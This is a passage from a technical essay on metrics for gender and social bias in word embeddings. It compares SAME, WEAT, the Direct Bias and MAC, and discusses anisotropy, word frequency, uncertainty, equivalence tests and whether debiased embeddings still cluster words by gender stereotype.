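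They drew the probabilities at random from normal distributions with averages from 25% to 75% male and standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.35. Moving the average creates a skew, and increasing the standard deviation creates stereotypes. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations of average and standard deviation, 330 in total. They then had each model predict the pronouns in a separate set of about 20 templates, and kept a model for further experiments only if its predictions matched the training probabilities with an R² above 0.7, where R² is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

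For single words, the average R² between the bias score and the training probability was about 0.4 for SAME, 0.1 for the Direct Bias and 0 for MAC. WEAT's individual bias had the same R² as SAME, because the two differ only by a constant factor within one model. This result therefore supports comparing a word's associations with the two groups, but not dividing by the group distance. The results also varied widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models may represent the biases nonlinearly, which would affect their predictions but not their cosines.

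They attribute the Direct Bias's poor result to its use of a principal component. In models where it did nearly as well as SAME, the principal component was on average 10.9° away from the difference between the group averages. In models where it did much worse, the average angle was 17.6°. A word with a Direct Bias of 0 could still have an individual bias of 19% of the maximum at the smaller angle and 30% at the larger.

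This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the Direct Bias also discards the sign. Schröder and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the Direct Bias with each probability's distance from 50%, rather than with the probability itself. They therefore tested it against a different quantity from the one they used for SAME, and perhaps one that is harder to predict.

The benefit of dividing by the group distance appears when one compares models. The five models for each combination had the same intended biases, so the spread of their word scores should have been similar. Schröder and colleagues measured how much this spread differed among the five, on average:

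| Score | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Direct Bias | 0.306 |
| WEAT individual bias | 0.150 |
| SAME | 0.121 |
| The models' own pronoun predictions | 0.096 |

The pronoun predictions give an idea of how much the models really differed. By that standard, the division removed about half of the excess variation in the individual bias. However, these were all versions of one model, and the group distance may vary much more between unrelated models.

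Across the whole list of occupations, Schröder and colleagues correlated each metric with the average, standard deviation and absolute size of the leans in a model's pronoun predictions. SAME correlated more strongly with the standard deviation and absolute size than WEAT did, and the stereotype score correlated more strongly still. The misplaced 1/m cannot have affected these correlations, because the number of occupations was the same for every model.

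Only the skew score had a statistically significant correlation with the average lean, and it was just 0.21. This is weak, considering that the intended average ranged from three-quarters female to three-quarters male. A metric can meet the equidistance condition and still miss much of the bias a model has learned. Schröder and colleagues conclude that no cosine metric fully captured the biases in their models.

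The experiment also put WEAT at a disadvantage. The researchers divided the occupations into two sets using ratings of real stereotypes, but they had assigned the new gender probabilities at random. WEAT therefore tested for the usual stereotypes in models that had just been trained on different ones. The comparison shows how much WEAT depends on guessing correctly which words belong together, but not how it performs when the guess is right.

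In a final test, the researchers scored random halves of the occupation list and compared the results with the score for the full list. The average change, as a fraction of each metric's range, was 0.0397 for WEAT, 0.0022 for the skew score, 0.0018 for the Direct Bias, 0.0016 for SAME and the stereotype score, and 0.0010 for MAC. MAC was the most stable even though it had been useless for predicting the biases of single words, so stability is not evidence of accuracy. Dividing by the full range also favors metrics whose scores stay within a small part of it, as averages of many small cosines tend to do. WEAT's average change was at least 18 times as large as any other metric's. Scale may partly explain this, but WEAT's dependence on two separate sets of words probably contributes.

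### What a low SAME score can hide

SAME has no false zeros, but a score near zero can still hide a severe bias. Suppose one job has a scaled bias of 0.5 and 1,000 others are neutral. SAME is then about 0.0005. The score would be about as low if all 1,001 jobs had a bias of 0.0005, which would matter in hardly any application. The average would badly mislead a company that hires for the one biased job.

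In a real embedding, the severe case would be even harder to spot, because no word is perfectly neutral. If the 1,000 other jobs were random vectors of 768 numbers, their average SAME would be about 0.0288, and adding the biased job would raise it to about 0.0293, a difference too small to notice. The root of the average squared bias is more sensitive, but it also looks small, at about 0.016 when the other jobs are perfectly neutral.

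Dividing by the group distance causes a different problem when that distance is small. In many language models, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* found that the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was 0.059 for word2vec, an older word embedding, but 0.821 for BERT, 0.954 for RoBERTa and 0.997 for GPT-2.

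If "he" and "she" had a cosine of 0.997, the distance between them would be about 0.077, and dividing by it would multiply every individual bias by 13. An error of 0.001 in the difference between two cosines would become an error of 0.013 in the scaled bias. Real differences grow by the same factor, so the scaling doesn't distort comparisons of words within a single model. It can distort comparisons between models, because noise in a model where the groups are close together may look like bias when compared with a model where they are further apart.

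Scores in such a model also cannot get near the theoretical maximum of 1. When two pronoun vectors have the same length, their difference is perpendicular to their midpoint, so a target whose cosine with the midpoint is 0.997 has a scaled bias of at most √(1 − 0.997²), or about 0.077. In word2vec, the corresponding limit is almost 1 because a typical word is nearly perpendicular to any other. A SAME of 0.05 would thus be fairly close to the practical maximum in GPT-2 but low in word2vec. SAME is still magnitude-comparable, because that property concerns all possible target vectors, not the ones a model produces.

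*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* proposes correcting the vectors before measuring bias. Its method, called whitening, subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary about equally in every direction. In GPT-2, whitening reduced the average cosine from 0.997 to 0.001. Across seven models and ten tests, 22 of 70 WEAT results gained or lost statistical significance. GPT-2's effect size for musical instruments and weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more closely associated with pleasantness than instruments are, to 1.05.

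A tester could also compute SAME on whitened vectors, and it would still be zero only when the associations in the whitened space are equal. But whitening changes the angles between vectors, so a word that was equidistant before whitening may not be afterward. For a search program that ranks documents by the original cosines, the original associations are the relevant ones.

Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the bias. A SAME of 0.5 could describe a list of jobs that all lean male, all lean female or divide evenly. If a debiasing method overcorrected every job from 0.3 to −0.3, the skew score would show the reversal but SAME would not change, and a developer who saw only SAME would conclude that the method had done nothing.

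### Reporting more than an average

Reporting the largest absolute scaled bias on the list is the simplest way to expose a severe case. This maximum meets the equidistance condition because it is zero only if every bias is zero. It is also magnitude-comparable. In the example with 1,001 jobs, the maximum is 0.5.

But the maximum depends on a single word, so one badly trained vector can determine it, and it can't show whether a problem is isolated or widespread. It also tends to rise with the length of the list. For random vectors of 768 numbers, the largest absolute cosine with a fixed direction is typically about 0.07 among ten words and 0.12 among 1,000. Maximums are therefore comparable only between lists of similar length, and identical lists are preferable.

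*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) instead breaks WEAT's single number into three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size. Level 2 gives a separate effect size for each set of targets. It shows, for example, whether old people's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, without comparing them to young people's names. Level 3 gives the average and standard deviation of the cosines for each of the four pairings of a target set with an attribute set.

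They applied this to the same GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used. In the table, a positive level 2 score means the targets are closer to the first attribute, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Targets | Attributes | Level 1 | Level 2, first targets | Level 2, second targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* |
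| Young names, old names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |

All four effect sizes at level 1 are large, but the associations behind them differ. Instruments are closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones, as expected. Young and old names are both closer to pleasant words, young names more so. The career and family result comes mainly from female names, whose average cosine is 0.23 with family words and 0.09 with career words. For mathematics and arts, the averages at level 3 differ by only about 0.01 in each case.

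Separate levels can also prevent a mistaken conclusion about change. Wolfe and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and text in the same vector space, with pictures of White and Black people. The effect size was 1.05 in favor of White people, but adding the phrase "a picture that brings to mind" before each attribute word changed it to −1.20. Level 2 shows that both sets of pictures were closer to unpleasant words with and without the phrase, so the only reversal was in which set was closer to them. A tester with only the two effect sizes would conclude that the racial bias had reversed.

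In embeddings trained on books from successive decades, the effect size for mathematics and arts fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. But at level 2 neither subject had a significant gender association in the 1990s, so the rise may not mean that an old stereotype returned. The level 2 result does not prove that there was no association, for the same reason that an insignificant WEAT result does not.

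Level 3 can also show that cosines are uninformative in a particular model. For the smallest version of GPT-2, Wolfe and colleagues found average cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99 across several tests, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less. They suggest that one might avoid relying on the effect sizes in such a case. SAME doesn't show this problem unless the tester also reports the group distance.

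ML-EAT can reveal a lean shared by both target sets, which WEAT misses, but it still averages over the words in each set, so opposite biases can cancel at every level. Suppose "engineer" has a cosine of 0.5 with the male word and 0.2 with the female word, and "secretary" has the reverse. Their average cosine is 0.35 with each word, and the standard deviations are equal too. These figures would be the same if "engineer" had a cosine of 0.5 with both words and "secretary" had 0.2 with both, so levels 2 and 3 cannot distinguish the biased jobs in the first case from the equidistant jobs in the second. Level 1 also depends on the other target set, and if opposite biases cancel in that set too, level 1 is 0 in both cases.

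Reporting the scaled bias of every word avoids this, because the full list includes what the summaries leave out. The next table compares four summaries and uses the correct form of the standard deviation for the stereotype score.

| Scaled biases | SAME | Skew | Stereotype | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs at 0.5, two at −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four jobs at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
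| One job at 0.5, 1,000 at 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 1,001 jobs at 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0005 |

SAME cannot distinguish the first two rows or the last two, and the maximum cannot distinguish the first three. Skew and stereotype together distinguish all four, but those two scores alone don't show that one job accounts for all the bias in the third row. A histogram would show an isolated bar at 0.5, and a sorted list would name the job.

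A full list does not rank models by itself, so researchers who want a ranking still have to choose a summary that suits their purpose. But publishing the individual biases takes little work, since a program has to compute them anyway and 258 occupations fit in a small spreadsheet. The file should also give the distance between the group averages, so that others can undo the division and see how large the differences in cosine were.

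## Is equal average similarity a sound standard of neutrality?

SAME gives zero exactly when every target has the same average similarity to each group. This guarantee is useful only if equal averages are a good sign that a word is neutral. Suppose a job title has cosines of 0.5 with "he", 0.3 with "she", 0.2 with "man" and 0.4 with "woman". Its average is 0.35 for each group, so its SAME is 0. Yet the title leans male by 0.2 on the first pair and female by 0.2 on the second. These differences cancel in the averages, and the same kind of cancellation occurred in the counterexample to the Direct Bias.

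### Pairs that disagree

In real embeddings, the direction of a word's measured bias can depend on which gendered pair is used. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with ten gendered pairs, one pair at a time. By RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way on all ten pairs, and the figure was similar for the individual bias. If each direction were a coin toss, only about 0.2% would do so, so the pairs clearly have something in common, even though they disagree on most professions.

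This finding is compatible with a seemingly contrary result in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021), which found that a word's scores were generally consistent across 23 gendered pairs. The paper measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing for how well a set of items works as a single scale, and alpha was mostly above the conventional threshold of 0.7. But alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs whose scores vary equally, an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7. The average over many pairs can therefore be quite stable even if the individual pairs often disagree.

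Bolukbasi and colleagues' stricter standard requires a neutral word to be equidistant from the two words in every pair, so differences in one pair can't cancel those in another. A metric based on this standard could average the absolute differences over the pairs, which gives 0.2 for the job title above.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define bias pair by pair, but they start from the training text. They call a word unbiased if a statistic based on how often it occurs near another word has the same value for both members of every pair. They prove that, under idealized conditions, removing every pair's difference from the word vectors achieves this, but removing only the principal component does not. The guarantee covers only the pairs used, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be biased between "policeman" and "policewoman".

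One drawback of the stricter standard is that it counts every quirk of a single word as bias, such as the use of "man" as a verb in "man the station". Averaging was meant to dilute these quirks. Another drawback is that the standard requires natural pairs. "He" goes with "she", but no particular male name goes with "Katie". Pairing the names differently would change the score, though not the set averages.

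Averaging the absolute differences is also more sensitive to noise than taking the ordinary average. Suppose a word is neutral, but each pair's difference contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 25 pairs, the ordinary average has a typical error of 0.01, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. The average of the absolute differences would be about 0.04, so the neutral word would look biased.

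Equal average similarity is a reasonable standard of neutrality when the concern is a bias that the words for a group share, but a poor one for an application that depends on particular words, such as a search in which one user types "he" and another types "she". Publishing the difference in similarity for each word pair lets readers check both the shared bias and the differences between particular words.

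### Choosing the words

The disagreement between pairs also explains how Ethayarajh and colleagues could make "door" more male than "curtain" with one pair of attribute words and more female with another. With one word in each attribute set and all vectors scaled to length 1, the bias of "door" minus the bias of "curtain" is:

(door − curtain) · (a − b)

The verdict depends only on whether the angle between these two differences is smaller or larger than 90°. A tester can reverse it by choosing gendered words whose difference puts the angle on the other side of 90°. With "girly" and "masculine" as attributes, even "bowtie" scored as more female than "corsage". Schröder and colleagues' rule that attribute words should differ only in the group would exclude "girly" and "masculine", but it would allow "woman" and "man", which produced one of the contradictory verdicts about the door.

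Longer word lists leave less room for manipulation, but a tester can also choose words that give a bias of zero. The job title at the start of this section has a bias of 0.2 with only "he" and "she", −0.2 with only "man" and "woman", and 0 with all four.

Small changes to the target word can also change the measured bias. Using "she" and "he", Zhang and colleagues found that "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Someone testing singular job titles could therefore reach a different conclusion from someone testing the plurals.

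The tester also has to decide which targets ought to be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues labeled a small set of words as gendered by definition and trained a classifier to find the rest. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the resulting list included "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". When they debiased every word not on this list, the method preserved 16.5% of the appropriate analogies among the stronger ones, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones.

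Their own method compares a word's overlap with two directions, one from pairs like "man" and "woman" and the other from stereotyped pairs like "doctor" and "midwife". It debiases only the words that overlap more with the stereotyped direction. It preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. That is a large improvement, but someone still has to decide which pairs are stereotyped.

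The 200 "gender-neutral" words in the same paper were a random sample of common words that were not on its other lists. One of them, "hormonal", had a RIPA of −0.551 (toward female), not far from −0.648 for "mom". Whether "hormonal" should be neutral depends on whether one regards it as a medical term or as part of a stereotype about women, and no calculation on the vectors can settle that.

### When the whole space leans

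Cosines also depend on how the vectors are distributed in the space. When vectors crowd into a narrow cone, which researchers call anisotropy, a biased word can look neutral, or the reverse. Suppose every vector in a three-dimensional space has a first entry of 10, which carries no information because all words share it. "He" is at (10, 1, 0) and "she" is at (10, −2, 0).

| Job | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | With "he", shared part removed | With "she", shared part removed |
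|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 1) | 0.990 | 0.976 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, −0.5, 1) | 0.984 | 0.984 | −0.447 | 0.447 |

In the original space, the first job leans male and the second is almost exactly equidistant. If we subtract the shared vector (10, 0, 0) from every word, the first job becomes neutral and the second leans strongly female.

The general reason is simple. Scale all word vectors to length 1, let m be their average, and write a target as t = m + x, where x is what distinguishes it from the average word. With â and b̂ as the averages of the two attribute sets, its individual bias is:

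s(t, A, B) = m · (â − b̂) + x · (â − b̂)

The first term is the same for every word and equals the vocabulary's average bias. If it isn't zero, a word with a bias of zero leans one way relative to the average word. This shift affects SAME but not the WEAT effect size, where any shift shared by all the words cancels out.

A tester can check for the problem by computing the average bias of a large, general vocabulary. In the Google News embedding, Zhang and colleagues found an average individual bias of −0.001 across 48,088 words and ten pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.053. Zero was therefore about the right neutral point for that vocabulary as a whole.

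### Whitening before measuring

The whitening method in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, from August 2026, is a broader correction. For each of the seven models, the researchers took up to 100,000 vectors based on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. From these they computed the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction and how those variations are related. They then replaced each word vector x with:

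z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Many transformations would make the vectors vary equally in every direction. This one, called ZCA whitening, changes them least on average. The researchers ran the ten WEAT tests and also checked, before and after whitening, how well cosines matched human ratings of word similarity in WordSim-353, a standard data set.

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Tests that changed significance | Correlation with human ratings, before | After |
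|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 of 10 | 0.686 | 0.661 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 of 10 | 0.477 | 0.586 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 of 10 | 0.718 | 0.734 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 of 10 | 0.536 | 0.532 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 of 10 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 of 10 | 0.446 | 0.559 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 0.263 | 0.620 |

Of the 22 results that changed, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests that compare European American and African American names. In GPT-2, a test of whether people see mental illness as more temporary or permanent than physical illness had an effect size of −0.01 before whitening, which would have been reported as no association, and 1.55 after whitening.

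There is good reason to prefer the whitened result for GPT-2, because the original cosines matched human judgments so poorly. The case is weaker for word2vec, where whitening changed three verdicts but slightly worsened the match with human judgments. The average cosine doesn't predict how much whitening will change the results, since RoBERTa's vectors are very crowded and only one of its tests changed. The researchers didn't check how much the results depend on the reference text. They sensibly recommend reporting both the original and whitened results.

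Some researchers working with newer models avoid the raw cosine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, project vectors onto a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant words, then compare the projections for different social groups. A shared component adds the same amount to every projection, so it cancels in the comparison. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, warn that fine-tuning can reshape the space and change cosine scores even if the bias stays the same. They describe each sentence by its similarities to 1,000 fixed sentences and compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A score of zero then means that the bias has not changed, so a model that was biased before fine-tuning could still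 score zero.

### Common words lean male even in shuffled text

Word frequency distorts cosines as well. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) found in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that the 100 most common words in the Google News embedding leaned strongly male on average. The near-zero average for the embedding's whole vocabulary hid this because most words are much rarer.

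To rule out the possibility that common words really do occur in more male contexts, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled the English Wikipedia, about 1.7 billion words, five times. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context, so no word can have a real association with either gender. They then trained word2vec and GloVe on the shuffled texts and averaged each word's bias over the five versions. Frequent words still leaned male, strongly so from about 10,000 occurrences. In GloVe, rare words leaned female.

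The equidistance condition counts these words as biased because their vectors are closer to one group. The metric measures the cosines correctly, but unequal cosines are a poor sign of bias here. The opposite error is also possible. If a rare job title occurs mostly with male words, GloVe's tendency to place rare words closer to female words could offset this and make the title look neutral.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is the difference in frequency between male and female words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because every shuffled version had the same imbalance.

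Ethayarajh and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect such an effect. In their idealized model, a word w with no gender association in the training text has the same inner product, p, with "he" and "she". The difference between its cosines is then:

cos(w, he) − cos(w, she) = (p / ‖w‖) × (1/‖he‖ − 1/‖she‖)

Unless p is zero, this is zero only if the two pronouns' vectors have the same length. In these models, length depends on frequency, so the words must also be equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought this would rarely matter for gender because pairs like "man" and "woman" occur about equally often. In the Wikipedia counts, however, "man" is almost twice as common as "woman".

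Valentini and colleagues instead count words directly. They score a word x as log(P(x | A) / P(x | B)), which compares how likely x is to appear near female words and near male words. In the shuffled texts, this score didn't clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. It measures bias in a text better, but it can't replace a test of the embedding, because training can change the associations. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "nurse" scored −0.190 in their training text and −1.047 in the embedding.

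### What is uncertain about a cosine?

For a fixed model and word list, the cosines are exact apart from rounding. Uncertainty arises when a tester generalizes to other words for the same groups, other job titles or a retrained model.

Du and colleagues measured some of this uncertainty by training word2vec and GloVe on three collections of text, 32 times each with different random starting points, for 192 embeddings. They scored words with the individual bias, RIPA and a third rule that counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbors lean each way. Most scores changed little between training runs, especially for common words. But consistency between the three rules was poor by the study's main measure, even though their scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words. The rules therefore seem to rank words similarly but give different sizes for the bias, which a tester needs to know to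 decide whether a word is neutral.

Whether related target words in a list got consistent scores depended on the training text. Mathematics words got consistent scores in embeddings trained on a science forum, but often did not in those trained on a history forum.

A score that hardly changes between training runs can still be wrong. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis on bias in language models, borrows the distinction between reliability and validity from psychology. A reliable measure gives consistent results, while a valid one measures what it is supposed to. The frequency effect probably causes a consistent error, since retraining on the same text wouldn't change how often "he" and "she" occur.

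### A model with error ranges

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* proposes replacing WEAT and MAC with a statistical model of the individual cosine distances. For each group-related word, such as "rabbi" or "mosque", the model estimates the average distance to four kinds of words: stereotypes about its own group, stereotypes about other groups, ordinary words about people, and neutral words. It has two levels:

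distance ~ Normal(average for this word and kind, σ)

average for this word and kind ~ Normal(overall average for this kind, spread for this kind)

The second level pools information across words, so an extreme estimate based on a few distances moves toward the overall average. The model starts with a prior that each overall average is probably near 1, the distance between unrelated words. It produces a range of plausible values for every average, which the paper reports as an 89% interval.

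If an embedding contains a stereotype, words for a group should be closer to stereotypes about that group than to stereotypes about other groups. For race and religion, the researchers found no such systematic difference in the Google News and GloVe embeddings. In the Reddit embedding, the distance from gendered words was about 0.6 to stereotypes about either gender and about 0.9 to racial and religious stereotypes. MAC would count this general closeness to gender stereotypes as bias, but the closeness is little evidence that each stereotype is associated with the expected gender.

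The researchers also reexamined Manzini and colleagues' hard debiasing. For gender, it mainly shifted the distances to both kinds of stereotype in the same direction. For religion, "muslim" kept its relative position even though the averages moved closer together. MAC improved in both cases, so the worry that it can reward a general shift was justified.

The paper is right that short lists leave a lot of uncertainty, but some of its arguments are weaker. It notes that 44% of neutral words in the Reddit embedding had cosines further from zero than 0.14, the average that Manzini and colleagues took as a sign of religious bias. Individual cosines vary much more than an average of 165 of them, so this doesn't show that an average of 0.14 is unremarkable.

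The paper also judges differences by whether the 89% intervals overlap, a test it describes as crude. For two independent and equally precise estimates, the intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 3.2 standard errors of one estimate, although 2.3 is enough for an 89% interval of the difference to exclude zero. The model may have the opposite problem, because treating distances to the same stereotype word as independent can make the intervals too narrow. The paper's results are therefore weak evidence that bias is absent.

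### Testing for a bias below a margin

An exact zero almost never occurs in real data, so a more useful claim is that the bias is smaller than a stated margin. Ordinary significance tests can't support this claim because their null hypothesis is that there is no bias. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the bias is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects this hypothesis for a word if the 90% confidence interval for its bias lies entirely within the margin.

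Suppose a job title has an average bias of 0.005 across a set of gendered pairs, and the differences for individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Number of pairs | 90% interval for the bias | Ordinary test | Equivalence test with a margin of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.054 to 0.064 | Not significant | Fails |
| 25 | −0.012 to 0.022 | Not significant | Passes |

The ordinary test gives the same result in both cases. The equivalence test requires enough data to rule out a bias of 0.03, so a tester can't pass it by using a short list.

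The tester has to base the margin on the intended use and should choose it before seeing the scores. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson treated a change of one standard deviation, 0.053 for the individual bias, as relevant. That threshold is convenient for comparing pairs but would be a poor margin for neutrality, because an embedding with larger biases would have a larger standard deviation and thus a more lenient test. For a search program, a better margin might be the largest difference that leaves the top ten results unchanged.

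Small margins require a lot of data. With the same standard deviation, a perfectly neutral word would need over 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.01. English has few gendered pairs as clean as "he" and "she", so a list that long would have to include many less suitable words. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* cites a 2020 analysis by Kawin Ethayarajh, who used a cautious mathematical bound to calculate that it would take more than 11,903 examples to establish bias with 95% confidence on WinoBias, a set of test sentences about occupations.

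The equidistance condition also applies to every target, so each word on the list would have to pass. If 258 neutral occupations each had an independent 99% chance of passing, the whole list would pass only about 7% of the time. A tester could instead make a claim about the average absolute bias, but a few words could then exceed the margin.

If an error affects all the pairs, as the lean toward male among common words does, adding more pairs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A tester could estimate the error by scoring control words that are about as common as the job titles but have no plausible connection to gender, then center the margin on their average score instead of zero.

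## If every neutral word is equidistant, is the system fair?

Suppose a tester has chosen sensible word lists, allowed for word frequency and established that every job title is equally similar to the male and female words. A program that uses the embedding could still treat men and women differently, because it can also use the distances between job titles. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether those distances still reveal gender stereotypes after debiasing.

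They used two debiased embeddings. One was the Google News embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had neutralized and equalized, so that neutral words are equally close to both words in dozens of gendered pairs. The other was GN-GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its training pushes most of the gender information into the last number of each vector, which a user can drop, and encourages the rest of each neutral word's vector to be at right angles to a gender direction.

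Gonen and Goldberg removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and looked up how far each remaining word had leaned toward "he" or "she" in an ordinary version of the same embedding. They then tried to recover these original leans from the debiased vectors in several ways:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and had an algorithm split them into two clusters without seeing any labels.
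- **Classification.** They took the 5,000 most biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it guess the original lean of the other 4,000.
- **Neighbors.** They counted how many of a word's nearest neighbors had originally leaned male, and correlated this with the word's own original lean.

| Result | Google News, original | Google News, debiased | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
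| Words in the expected cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between neighbors and original lean | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would get about 50% in the first two rows. Debiasing reduced every figure, but most of the stereotype information remained. "Nurse", for example, was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

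The percentages describe unusually biased words. The 1,000 words in the clustering test made up about 4% of the Google News vocabulary that Gonen and Goldberg used, and included "breastfeeding" and "petite" on one side and "burly" and "training_camp" on the other. Typical words would probably be harder to sort. The correlation for professions is more relevant to job titles, and it fell the most for the Google News embedding.

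### How equidistant words can still cluster

A small example shows why equidistance leaves clusters in place. In three dimensions, put "he" at (3, 4, 0) and "she" at (−3, 4, 0), so that the first number is the gender direction. Suppose debiasing has set this number to 0 for four jobs:

| Job | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Cosine with "engineer" | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
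| Engineer | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1 | −0.28 |
| Pilot | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Secretary | (0, 4, −3) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Nurse | (0, 3, −4) | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.28 | 1 |

Every job is equidistant from the two pronouns, so SAME, which averages the absolute scaled biases, is 0. But the sign of the third number still separates the stereotypically male jobs from the stereotypically female ones. Adding more gendered pairs would not change the score if their words also differed only in the first number, because every job would be equidistant from the two words in each of those pairs too.

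Removing one direction out of 300 from a real embedding barely changes how similar most words are to each other. The 327 occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues scored had an average absolute cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. If two jobs on the same side of that direction each have a cosine of 0.08 with it and a cosine of 0.5 with each other, neutralizing them lowers their similarity only to about 0.497.

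Gonen and Goldberg argue that these remaining similarities matter more for discrimination than closeness to "he" or "she". The résumés that a program screens may contain no pronouns. If past employers favored men, the program can learn to favor words from the male cluster, and also similar words that were not in its training data.

### Is this evidence against cosine metrics?

In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues deny that the clusters count against cosine metrics, and suggest other explanations. One is that the debiasing was not thorough. This is a good objection to the GN-GloVe result, since the training only encouraged neutral words to be at right angles to the gender direction. It is much weaker for the Google News embedding, where, as Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge, the method removes the chosen gender direction perfectly and the words still cluster.

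Schröder and colleagues also quote a warning from Ethayarajh and colleagues that debiasing with one set of word pairs guarantees nothing about other pairs. Gonen and Goldberg's own results partly support this explanation. They ran three WEAT tests with male and female first names instead of words like "girl" and "brother", which the debiasing had handled well. All three still found significant associations in both embeddings:

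| Test with male and female names | p-value, debiased Google News | p-value, GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0 | 0.000077 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.00016 | 0.00031 |
| Science and arts | 0.0467 | 0.0064 |

So a cosine metric could detect some of the remaining bias if the tester used names. In the small example, if "John" is at (3, 0, 4) and "Amy" is at (−3, 0, −4), the cosine of "engineer" is 0.64 with "John" and −0.64 with "Amy". A tester who used these names would find that the jobs are not equidistant. But this reply explains only part of the result, because the four jobs would form the same two clusters even if no such names existed.

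The last explanation is that the clusters reflect something other than gender, such as types of occupation that happen to line up with stereotypes. This is plausible for many of the words. Several of the most male-leaning ones come from sports reporting, and several of the most female-leaning ones concern clothing or motherhood. A good embedding should keep sports words together. Removing an unrelated direction and checking whether a classifier could recover it equally well would settle how much of the effect is specific to gender, but Gonen and Goldberg did not run that control.

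However, this last reply is a better defense of the metrics than of the embeddings. If a résumé program marks down applicants for words that mostly women use, it matters little to those women whether the words cluster by gender or by topic. The metrics may correctly measure similarity to gendered words, but an embedding that scores zero can still contribute to discrimination in this way.

### What removing a concept guarantees

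Later research on "concept erasure" targets the information a classifier can recover. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact condition for linear predictors, which multiply each number in a vector by a weight and add up the results. The groups have the same average vector if and only if no linear predictor can predict a vector's group with lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex measure of loss.

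One direction of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector. With a convex loss, replacing each output with its group's average can't increase the expected loss. If the groups have the same average vector, this replacement gives everyone the same output, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor.

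Equidistance concerns the distances between each neutral word and the gendered words, while Belrose and colleagues' condition concerns the distance between the averages of two groups of vectors. The groups can be words labeled by stereotype, as in the small example, or biographies labeled by the person's gender.

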